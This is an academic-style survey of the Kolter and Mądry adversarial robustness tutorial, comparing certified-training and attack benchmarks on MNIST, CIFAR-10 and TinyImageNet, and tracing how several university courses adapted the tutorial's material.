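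They report the best certified results for ReLU networks on all five of their benchmarks. However, in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) got similar or better results by tuning older methods more thoroughly. The table gives certified errors. TinyImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes.

| Benchmark | Intervals, Mao and colleagues | MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | AD-CERT | Older methods, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues |
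|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 1.74% | 1.63% | 1.47% | not tested |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 6.20% | 6.10% | 6.02% | 6.00% (intervals) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 44.01% | 35.59% | 34.92% | 35.46% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 64.72% | 64.59% | 64.16% | 64.65% (intervals) |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 80.18% | 72.27% | 71.81% | 69.33% (MTL-IBP) |

Newer methods have helped a lot at small ε on photographs but hardly at all at larger ε, where plain intervals, the method in the notebook, are still competitive. AD-CERT's lead at ε = 8/255 is about half a percentage point, which is roughly the uncertainty De Palma reports for his own method at that ε.

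All of these figures may be somewhat optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers in this field commonly use the test images to choose their settings, and Kaulen's team did the same to keep its results comparable. When the team chose settings on separate images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse.

Changing the kind of network has helped more at ε = 8/255. SortNet, whose scores cannot change by more than the largest pixel change, has a certified error of 59.61%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this ε.

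Certified training also still greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT misclassifies 46% of them, while its teacher misclassifies 26%. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also notes that until very recently, bound-based training worked only with a narrow range of network types.

Kolter and Mądry ended their chapter by warning that MNIST makes robustness look easier than it is. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they put the best error under attack at 55% and the best certified error above 70%. The best certified error has since fallen to about 60%, but by 2023 the best error under attack had fallen to about 29%. The gap has grown from about 15 percentage points to about 30, though it isn't purely due to method, because the networks behind the two newer figures also differ in size and training data.

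## What the notebooks' teaching choices make clear and what they hide

Kolter and Mądry made four choices that largely determine what a reader learns from their notes. They start with a linear classifier, sort methods by the kind of bound each gives, write their attacks by hand, and use MNIST for nearly every experiment. Using MNIST has the most serious drawback, because it hides how badly a robust network can do on new images and how much data and computation are needed to improve it.

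### Starting with a linear classifier

Readers can solve the inner maximisation by hand for a linear classifier before they move on to neural networks, where it can't be solved that way. Parts of the linear solution reappear in the later attacks, where FGSM and PGD use the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of the weights.

The formula is also a good way to test attack code. On a two-class linear classifier, PGD with enough steps has to reach exactly the loss the formula gives, so a lower loss means the attack has a bug. On a deep network, a low loss under attack could mean a bug or a robust network.

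The linear case makes robust training look easier than it is, because the objective is convex, training requires no attack, and the attack error equals the certified error. A reader who moves on from this chapter could easily conclude that the inner maximisation is the only hard part.

### Sorting methods by the bound they give

Kolter and Mądry sort methods into lower bounds, exact answers and upper bounds. The error rate measured by an attack is a lower bound that better attacks can only raise, while a certified error rate is an upper bound that better proofs can only lower. A reader who understands this won't mistake a failed attack for a proof of safety, as the designers of many broken defences in effect did.

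The scheme is less useful for choosing a training method, since training with interval bounds produced better networks than training with tighter bounds, and the training loss of a newer method such as MTL-IBP is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified and adversarially trained networks also aren't interchangeable. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that certified defences often slow down predictions or withstand attacks less well than adversarially trained networks do.

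Sorting methods this way also focuses attention on how accurately they solve the inner problem, though most of the error may come from elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group published in 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they tried. RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a much more varied set of attacks, which is less than two points lower. But when Schmidt and colleagues trained a network of the same type, its accuracy under attack was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images.

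### Writing the attacks by hand

The notebook's PGD function is about a dozen lines long. It takes a network, images and labels, and returns δ. Readers can swap in their own attack without changing the training loop, or change the attacker's loss by editing one line. This prepares them well to test defences, since a serious test needs an attack designed for the particular defence.

However, a short attack can be weaker than it looks. The notebook's function returns the last δ even if an earlier one caused a higher loss, and it never checks that the pixels are valid. The PGD function in Bhagoji's (2024) *Adversarial Examples for ML*, a lecture notebook that also uses MNIST, fixes both problems by keeping the most damaging perturbation it finds for each image and clipping the result to the valid range. But it needs 11 arguments, compared with seven in Kolter and Mądry's version, and its main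 loop is much harder to read.

Bhagoji's settings have a different weakness. Each attack targets one randomly chosen wrong digit, in both training and testing. A network might resist every attempt to make it read a 4 as a 1 but still be easy to fool into reading it as a 9, so its measured accuracy may be too high.

How much a plain PGD attack overstates robustness depends on the network, and a tester can't know in advance whether the error will be small or large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the usual difference between PGD and AutoAttack at about one percentage point on CIFAR-10. But *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for a network trained with a fast variant of FGSM.

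AutoAttack didn't exist in 2018, though general attack libraries did. Today a course can easily combine the two approaches. RobustBench users can load a published robust network with one function call, and one network in the installation guide has a known accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack. If that network still has 75% accuracy on the full test set under a student's own PGD attack, the attack is too weak. This gives students a reference value for deep networks, roughly as the linear formula does for linear ones, although AutoAttack's figure gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

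### From digits to photographs

MNIST works well for teaching because every experiment runs in minutes, readers can judge whether an altered digit is still legible, and the networks are small enough that exact verification is sometimes possible.

Kolter and Mądry's closing warning about MNIST was justified. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the two robust digit networks end with an attack error of 2.86% and a certified error of 9.67%. For the best CIFAR-10 networks of 2018, these errors were about 55% and over 70%, even though the attacker was limited to 8/255, less than a third of the notebook's 0.1.

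MNIST is unusually easy because nearly all its pixels are black or white. Schmidt and colleagues added a layer that rounds each pixel to black or white, and got nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1 without changing anything else in the network or its training. The notebook's low attack error is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training is needed. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is much stronger, since no such trick works there.

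Researchers have cut the CIFAR-10 error under attack by more than half since 2018. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) identifies the most robust network on RobustBench as the one in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues started with a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained, and modified it without retraining it. The table shows error rates at ε = 8/255, using AutoAttack for the error under attack.

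| Network | Extra training images | Clean error | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 12.9% | 56.0% |
| Best without extra images, late 2020 | none | 14.7% | 42.9% |
| Best overall, late 2020 | yes | 8.9% | 34.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 6.3% | 26.3% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | the same network, modified | 6.4% | 24.7% |

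Most of this progress took far more data and computation than a teaching notebook could use. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million more with image-generating models and showed the network 500 million images in all, attacking each with ten PGD steps. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, while the notebook's adversarial training took about 6 × 10¹⁴ by a rough count. The CIFAR-10 network therefore used over a million times as much computation, and its error under attack was still about nine times as high.

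Amini and colleagues' modification adds almost no computation by comparison. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to their average over the training set with that average. They reason that small variations around the average carry little information about the class but give an attacker something to exploit. But the replaced values have a gradient of zero, which can make gradient attacks fail without making the model more robust. The last 1.6 points of improvement are therefore less certain than the rest.

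More computation alone probably won't make networks fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as they used. This extrapolates far beyond their data, but it suggests that better methods will matter more than larger training runs.

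### The part of the talk that never became a chapter

The unwritten fifth chapter would presumably have covered some of the same material as Mądry's closing part of the talk. Without it, the notes lack the best explanation of why CIFAR-10 is so much harder than MNIST.

Schmidt and colleagues measured the gap between training and test accuracy under attack that Mądry showed in his slides. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. In the digit notebook, by contrast, the error under attack was 1.83% on training images and 2.83% on test images, a gap of only one percentage point.

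Schmidt and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind can come from having too little data. Their argument works for linear classifiers, so readers can follow it using the tools in the tutorial's second chapter.

Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels. Pixel i averages θᵢ in one class and −θᵢ in the other, where θᵢ is 1 or −1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides most of this signal. A learner who sees just one labelled image can reverse its signs if it comes from the second class, then use it as the weights w. On new images, the margin then averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

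But w consists mostly of noise copied from the training image, which makes ‖w‖₁ about 40,700. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, or about 20,300, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. If the learner averages ten training images instead, much of the noise cancels and ‖w‖₁ falls to about 15,100. The attacker can now lower the margin by only 7,500, and the error under attack is below 1%.

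The theorem shows that the learner can't avoid this with a better learning method. In this model of the data, one image is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of pixels. The digit experiment doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST has more than 12,000 training images of zeros and ones.

#### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Kolter studied robust overfitting, in which test accuracy under attack peaks and then declines as training continues. Robey and colleagues tried to prevent this with BETA. Long training usually harms ordinary deep networks much less, so practitioners had habitually trained to the end.

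Rice, Wong and Kolter found that stopping training when robust accuracy peaks matched the gains from nearly all the recent improvements to adversarial training. On RobustBench, their network has 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a network trained with TRADES, a popular loss that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images, has 53.08%. This gives their finding some support, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because their network was twice as wide as the TRADES one.

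The digit notebook may show slight robust overfitting. Over the last four passes, the error on attacked test images rose from 2.76% to 2.79%, 2.82% and 2.83%, while the error on attacked training images fell from 2.03% to 1.83%. But the rise is only seven images out of 10,000, and a reader would have no reason to notice it.

Huang and colleagues call synthetic images from diffusion models arguably the most effective remedy so far. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. In the approach they describe, the model needs no real images beyond the original training set. By 2023, a network using such images had reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, the best network without extra images had the same basic architecture and reached 57.14%.

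This complicates Schmidt and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 might be too small for training a standard convolutional network robustly. If a generator trained on the same 50,000 images can raise accuracy by more than 13 points, those images contained more useful information than earlier methods extracted. The theorem still holds for its own model of the data, but photographs have more structure than noisy pixels, and a generator can use that structure.

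#### The price in ordinary accuracy

More data can't always prevent robustness from reducing accuracy. In the talk, Mądry presented a 2018 theorem by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showing that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can differ even when the learner knows everything about the data.

Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. There are also 100 weak features, each with an average of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. If the weak features vary independently, their sum has an average of 30 times the label and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.6 can move every weak average to −0.3 times the label, which makes the sign of the sum wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't change the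 sign of the strong feature, so a robust classifier has to rely on that feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

The theorem shows that such a conflict is possible but doesn't show that photographs contain one. In practice, robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The true gap may be larger, since many of the robust networks were trained on extra images. The digit notebook shows no such gap.

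#### More meaningful gradients

Mądry also described a benefit of robust training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which changes would most affect the network's answer. In an ordinary network, this gradient usually looks like random noise, but in a robust one it tends to follow the object's outlines. The linear experiment shows a simple version of this effect, with Zhang's perturbation pattern looking more like a zero after robust training.

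In another slide, Mądry and Kolter alter a picture of a bird until each kind of network classifies it as a primate. An ordinary network can change its answer with no visible change to the bird, whereas a robust one requires changes that begin to look like a primate. Mądry asked whether robust networks might therefore act as a limited kind of image generator.

This benefit makes robustness harder to measure. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Of those, 39% looked enough like the wrong class to mislead most of the people too. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

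An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains some images whose correct label has changed, so part of the remaining attack error on CIFAR-10 counts correct predictions as mistakes. Four labellers are too few to determine exactly how much. The problem is less likely to affect the digit notebook, since Zhang thought changes twice as large still wouldn't fool a person.

### Two notebooks that made other choices

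The University of Amsterdam's *Tutorial 10* teaches adversarial attacks very differently, using ResNet34, a network already trained on ImageNet's photographs, so students see attacks on realistic images from the start. On 5,000 photographs, FGSM raises the error from 19.10% to 93.56% by changing each colour value by about one brightness level.

Students then train adversarial patches, small squares that make the network see a chosen object wherever they appear in a picture. A 64-by-64-pixel patch covers 8% of the image, and each of the five patches of that size works at least 96% of the time. The attacker's problem differs from the one in Kolter and Mądry's notes. Instead of choosing a separate δ for each image, the attacker looks for one patch p that works on all of them:

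maximise over p: the average, over images and positions, of log(probability of the target class).

A patch like this is also closer to a physical attack, since someone could print it and stick it on an object. A patch trained on ResNet34 to produce "pineapple" still worked 65% of the time on a second network with a different design, which shows students directly that attacks can transfer.

The notebook is much weaker on defence. It doesn't cover the min-max problem, PGD or certified bounds, and says "not much" can be done to protect a network. It says training on FGSM examples usually moves the network from one weak spot to another, but doesn't try a stronger attack. It also recommends defensive distillation as a common trick, although Mądry used it as an example of a broken defence. A student who had worked through Kolter and Mądry's notes would know to ask which attacks the method had withstood.

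Bhagoji's notebook is closer to Kolter and Madry's, with hand-written PGD and adversarial training, but it doesn't compute upper bounds on the worst-case loss. Students see accuracy under attack rise but can't tell how far a better attack might lower it again. He ends by asking why so much research continues if robust training solves the problem. His MNIST experiment can't show students why, but repeating it on CIFAR-10 would quickly do so.

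None of the three sets of notes includes data on what students learned, so this comparison is limited to their content. A useful test would be to give students a network that defeats PGD by hiding its gradients and see who notices. Zhang believed he had failed to reproduce the linear experiment, but he was probably mistaken, which is a minor reason not to rely on runnable code alone.

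## How university courses reused the tutorial

At least six courses have used or recommended Kolter and Mądry's tutorial. One lecturer based a whole lecture on it, others borrowed a picture or a few numbers, and MIT's notes list it as extra reading. The most recent of these lectures took place in August 2025, almost seven years after the talk in Montréal.

These six courses are easy to find because their slides or notes are public, mostly in English, and name the tutorial or its website. A search would miss lecturers who keep their slides behind a university login or borrow an example without credit. There is also no full list of courses on adversarial robustness, so we can't estimate from six cases what share of them used the tutorial. Counting citations or copied code repositories wouldn't give us that share either, since citation indexes mostly ignore lecture slides and anyone can copy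 a repository without teaching from it. The six cases are much better evidence of what lecturers kept, dropped and changed.

### A lecture built on the tutorial, and its shorter successor

Gu put the tutorial's web address on the first of his 2021 slides and described the lecture as based on an "ICML 2018 tutorial". The tutorial was given at NeurIPS, and his 2022 slides repeat the mistake. Neither set of slides names a university.

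Gu's 2021 lecture follows the original very closely. Its 74 slides cover nearly all of the tutorial, including the closing part on robustness beyond security. One slide has the same title as one in Mądry and Kolter's talk, "A Limitation of the (Supervised) ML Framework", and Gu's list of permitted perturbations ends with the same invitation to add whichever one you need. The main omission is the linear classifier. Gu mentions that FGSM is the optimal attack on a two-class linear model but leaves out the derivation.

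Gu added 13 slides on attacks in the physical world. One example is a set of stickers that makes a network misread a stop sign. The stickers have to work from many angles and in different light, so the attacker solves

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + (1/k) Σᵢ J(xᵢ + M·δ, y_target).

Here x₁ to x_k are pictures of the same sign, J is the loss on the label the attacker wants, and λ weights the size of the change. The mask M allows changes only in chosen places, so that the result looks like ordinary vandalism. To choose those places, the attacker first solves the problem with an ℓ1 norm, which favours a few large changes over many small ones and so picks out the most vulnerable parts of the sign.

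Two of Gu's other examples have no norm limit. In DeepBillboard, the attacker designs one roadside advertisement that misleads a self-driving car's steering in every frame as the car passes. In a "phantom" attack, a drone projects a picture of a pedestrian or a road sign, and a driver-assistance system reacts as if it were real. Gu points out that DeepBillboard assumes drivers ignore billboards, while the phantom attackers put their image where drivers are unlikely to look. Gilmer and colleagues had complained that researchers studied tiny perturbations that no real attacker needed. These examples at least avoid that problem.

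A year later, Gu renamed the lecture "Adversarial Attacks" and cut it to 53 slides. He removed all 14 slides on exact verification, relaxation and interval bounds, along with the part on robustness beyond security, but kept the 13 slides on physical attacks. He may have moved verification to another lecture. His description of the inner maximisation still includes ensuring that no adversarial example exists, though the slides no longer contain any method for doing so.

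In the shorter 2022 version, Gu corrected his 2021 definition of the worst perturbation δ\* from the maximum loss to the perturbation that attains it. He also added attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

But he introduced a mistake on a slide marked "Important", where he wrote that maximising the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising the true class's score. Suppose a network gives the true class a score of 8 and two wrong classes scores of 5 and 1. Lowering all three scores by 4 halves the true class's score but leaves every probability, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Raising the 5 to 9 instead makes the prediction wrong without changing the true class's score. An attack that only minimised the true class's score would make the first change, which is useless, rather than the second.

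Both years' slides also wrongly say that salt-and-pepper noise has a large ℓ2 norm but not a large ℓ∞ norm. This noise turns scattered pixels completely black or white, so its ℓ∞ norm is usually close to the largest possible value. Neither mistake comes from Kolter and Mądry. Both are small, but a student who learned the subject only from these slides would struggle to notice them.

### A French lecture that kept the proofs

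Mayoue and Gouy-Pailler (2023) also kept much of the tutorial's theory in *Robustesse des réseaux de neurones face aux attaques adversariales*, a lecture for the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission. The mathematics begins with linear models, under a heading that credits the example to Kolter and Mądry. The lecture then lists the tutorial's three strategies for the inner problem.

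The second half covers defence. Mayoue and Gouy-Pailler discuss adversarial training, then the convex relaxation of ReLU networks and provable defence, and finally classifiers that use randomness. They mention exact verification only in the list of strategies. Their three references are a textbook by Kevin Murphy, the tutorial, and a 2019 course on robustness by Jerry Li.

A copy of these slides is public because someone else put it in a code repository. There could easily be similar lectures whose slides nobody has copied.

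### Borrowed pictures and numbers

Haim credits the tutorial on only one slide of his November 2021 lecture at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, which labels accuracies as errors. His introduction to FGSM is his own and starts with an attack that fails. He adds the gradient of the loss, without limiting the size of the change, to a photograph that a network classifies as a pig with 89.7% confidence. The network then classifies the image as hay. With ten times the gradient, it classifies the image as a pig again, with 44.7% confidence, and with a hundred times, as a fireguard. Haim asks whether this counts as an adversarial example and tells students that the perturbation δ has to be small. Limiting each pixel's change to ε and keeping only the gradient's signs gives FGSM.

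This approach gives students a reason for the limit before they see a formula. Unlike Kolter and Mądry's linear chapter, it doesn't explain why the signs are the right choice.

Haim's summary also replaces proof with testing. He first tells students that a defender needs to prove that the box around an image contains no adversarial examples. On the next slide, the defender needs to prove only that such examples are very hard to find, and on the third, Haim changes "prove" to "evaluate". Much of the field had made the same compromise, but the lecture doesn't show students the methods that avoid it.

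Cevher's (2022) EPFL lecture, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, reused the tutorial's picture of handwritten digits before and after an FGSM attack on slide 9. When Cevher taught the lecture again in autumn 2023, he moved the picture to the appendix, together with FGSM and the derivation for linear models. This left more room in the main lecture for recent research, including his group's work on Danskin's theorem and on separate losses for attacker and trainer. He still cited the tutorial in the main lecture as evidence that multi-step attacks are stronger than FGSM.

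Cevher uses adversarial training mainly as an example of min-max optimisation, in a course about optimisation. Another of his examples is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. He also extends the min-max problem to deal with unfairness between classes. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 51% accuracy under attack but got only 23.5% on its worst class. His remedy is a second maximum:

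minimise over θ: max over classes c of (average over images in c of max over δ of the loss).

The trainer now has to improve whichever class is doing worst. On his slides, this raises the worst class's accuracy and barely changes the average, or even improves it.

The courses' different names for PGD may confuse students who compare them. Gu called the version that uses only the gradient's signs "projected steepest descent" in 2021 and simply "PGD" in 2022. Cevher says the literature incorrectly uses "projected gradient descent" for what he calls proximal gradient ascent, and he describes the sign-based version as several steps of FGSM.

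### Robust error rates attached to the wrong training method

Sharan (2025) opened *CSCI 699*, a University of Southern California course on trustworthy machine learning, with the tutorial's picture of a pig. He labels it "pig" at 90% and "airplane" at 99.9%, and says he adapted it from the tutorial's website. In the same lecture, he shows the tutorial's FGSM digits, with credit, and a small table of MNIST results at ε = 0.1, without a source.

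| Network | Clean error | FGSM error |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 1.1% | 41.7% |
| Robust ConvNet | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The table almost certainly comes from the tutorial too. Kolter and Mądry's notebook gives a clean error of 1.06% for its ordinary network, and a clean error of 0.85% and an FGSM error of 2.58% for its adversarially trained network. Three of Sharan's four numbers match these when rounded to one decimal place.

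However, Kolter and Mądry trained that network on PGD examples and used FGSM only to test it. Sharan shows the numbers next to a training procedure that uses FGSM. A student would naturally conclude that training on FGSM examples lowers the error to 2.6%.

Haim reports results for both kinds of training on MNIST. The table gives them as errors instead of accuracies.

| Training | Clean error | FGSM error | PGD error |
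|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3% | 59.3% | 92.7% |
| On FGSM examples | 2.8% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| On PGD examples | 2.0% | 3.9% | 4.1% |

Haim's network differs from the tutorial's, so the absolute numbers aren't comparable with Sharan's. But within Haim's experiment, training on FGSM examples gave a higher error than training on PGD examples, even against an FGSM attack.

Sharan eventually gives his students the right advice, warning them that defences often work only against the attack they were designed for. He also introduces PGD and shows the 2017 CIFAR-10 results of Mądry's group, in which PGD completely defeated the FGSM-trained network.

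### Lecture notes older than the tutorial they recommend

The notes for lecture 11 of MIT's 6.883, *Science of Deep Learning*, recommend the tutorial as supplementary reading, along with three blog posts. The notes are dated 14 March 2018, almost nine months before the tutorial took place.

Later revisions explain this. Mądry and colleagues credit three students with writing up the lecture, and Andrew Ilyas and Dimitris Tsipras with revising the notes. The reference list includes a February 2019 paper on evaluating robustness, so at least some of the revision happened after that. The original lecture can't have drawn on the tutorial. Mądry taught both, so the lecture was more likely a source for the tutorial.

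The notes include the example of a pig image altered so that a network classifies it as an airliner, along with the min-max problem, Danskin's theorem, FGSM and PGD. They don't cover certified bounds, which were Kolter's speciality. They also compare adversarial training with data augmentation, a standard technique that randomly shifts, rotates or otherwise alters the training images. Augmentation replaces the maximum over δ with an average over random changes, so it can prepare a network for typical changes and still leave it vulnerable to the worst one.

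### What lecturers kept

All these lectures teach the min-max problem in some form, but few of them teach students how to prove that a network is safe.

| Lecture | Worst case for a linear model | Exact verification | Certified bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MIT, 2018, later revised | yes | no | no |
| Gu, 2021 | result only | yes | yes |
| Haim, Weizmann, 2021 | no | no | no |
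| Gu, 2022 | result only | no | no |
| Mayoue and Gouy-Pailler, CEA, 2023 | yes | named only | yes |
| Cevher, EPFL, 2023 | in the appendix | no | no |
| Sharan, USC, 2025 | yes | no | in the next lecture |

Time is probably one reason. A lecturer can explain FGSM on one slide, while Gu needed 14 for verification. Students also have to understand the bounds on each unit before the integer program makes sense. Cevher's lecture also had to cover generative networks, and Sharan's began with an introduction to machine learning.

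Another reason is that lecturers now have an alternative that is easier to apply to large networks. The course schedule by Razaviyayn and Sharan lists certified robustness for the second lecture, on 3 September 2025, together with randomised smoothing. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning class on at least a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

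σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the safe radius is about 1.16.

Randomised smoothing doesn't need limits on every unit, so it works with a network of any size or design. But the basic guarantee is for ℓ2 perturbations, and it holds only with high confidence, because p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known version in 2019, too late for the tutorial.

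The courses reproduced Danskin's theorem more consistently than its conditions. Kolter and Mądry warned that it needs the exact maximum, and Gu repeats the warning in both years. Sharan states the theorem without conditions, though he describes adversarial training only as "inspired by" it. Cevher says the worst perturbation must also be unique. The MIT notes require the loss to be convex in the parameters and state that this rules out deep networks. But convexity isn't enough for the equation they print, because a convex worst-case loss can still have corners, as |θ| does at zero.

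The runnable code, arguably the most distinctive part of the notes, hardly appears in these lectures. On their slides, Gu, Haim, Cevher and Sharan don't ask students to run the notebooks, although they might in an assignment elsewhere. Sharan switches to live code during his lecture, but he uses it to demonstrate gradient descent.

### Talks and study notes outside courses

People who studied the tutorial on their own used its code more. Zhang presented it to a group called the AISIG Team on 21 September 2020, and his slides reproduce both the experiments and the mathematics. He mostly followed the written chapters, but he adapted his opening slides from the live talk, changing "Machine Learning: The Success Story" to "Deep Learning: The Success Story".

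The lesson notes *Introduction to adversarial robustness* say at the top that the lesson comes from the tutorial. They cover only the first chapter and rebuild the pig attack with the writer's own helper functions for loading and rescaling the photograph. The Korean notes on the third chapter and the Chinese blog post on the linear experiment also include code from the tutorial.

Rerunning the code, unlike copying a picture or a table, lets people find out when their results don't match the published ones. Zhang noticed that his error rate under attack was far below the published rate, though he probably misjudged the cause. A student looking at Sharan's table couldn't notice such a mismatch, because there is no second result to compare it with.

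### Courses that teach from the original papers

CISPA, a German research centre for information security, ran a robust machine learning course in the winter of 2023 that covered almost everything in the tutorial, though its schedule doesn't list the tutorial. For the lecture on adversarial examples, students read the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM. They read the 2017 paper from Mądry's group a week later, and Wong and Kolter's paper on provable defences and a paper on randomised smoothing the following week. Later lectures covered the conflict between robustness and accuracy, and robust overfitting. The course was therefore more complete than the tutorial's notes, which lack the chapter on the drawbacks and benefits of robustness.

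Columbia University took a similar approach in spring 2021, with separate weeks for the FGSM paper, the PGD paper and Reluplex, an early exact verifier for ReLU networks. *IST 597* (2026), a course on trustworthy machine learning, also assigns Wong and Kolter's paper for its first lecture on verification. ETH Zurich's course goes considerably further than the tutorial. It covers convex relaxations, branch and bound, randomised smoothing and certified training, and students build a system as a group project.

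Finding the min-max problem in a syllabus is poor evidence that the lecturer used the tutorial. Haim credits the formula to the 2017 paper from Mądry's group, and the University of Waterloo's slides cite the same group's work. Cevher instead cites the 2015 paper by Huang and colleagues. Even the pig example isn't conclusive, since it also appears in the MIT notes.

Lecturers can also follow other ready-made courses. *Robust Machine Learning*, a 2025 course hosted on Bhagoji's website, points students to similar courses by Jerry Li and Jacob Steinhardt. It also links to RobustBench and to JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attacks that get language models to produce harmful answers. Such attacks weren't yet a research topic when Kolter and Mądry wrote their notes.
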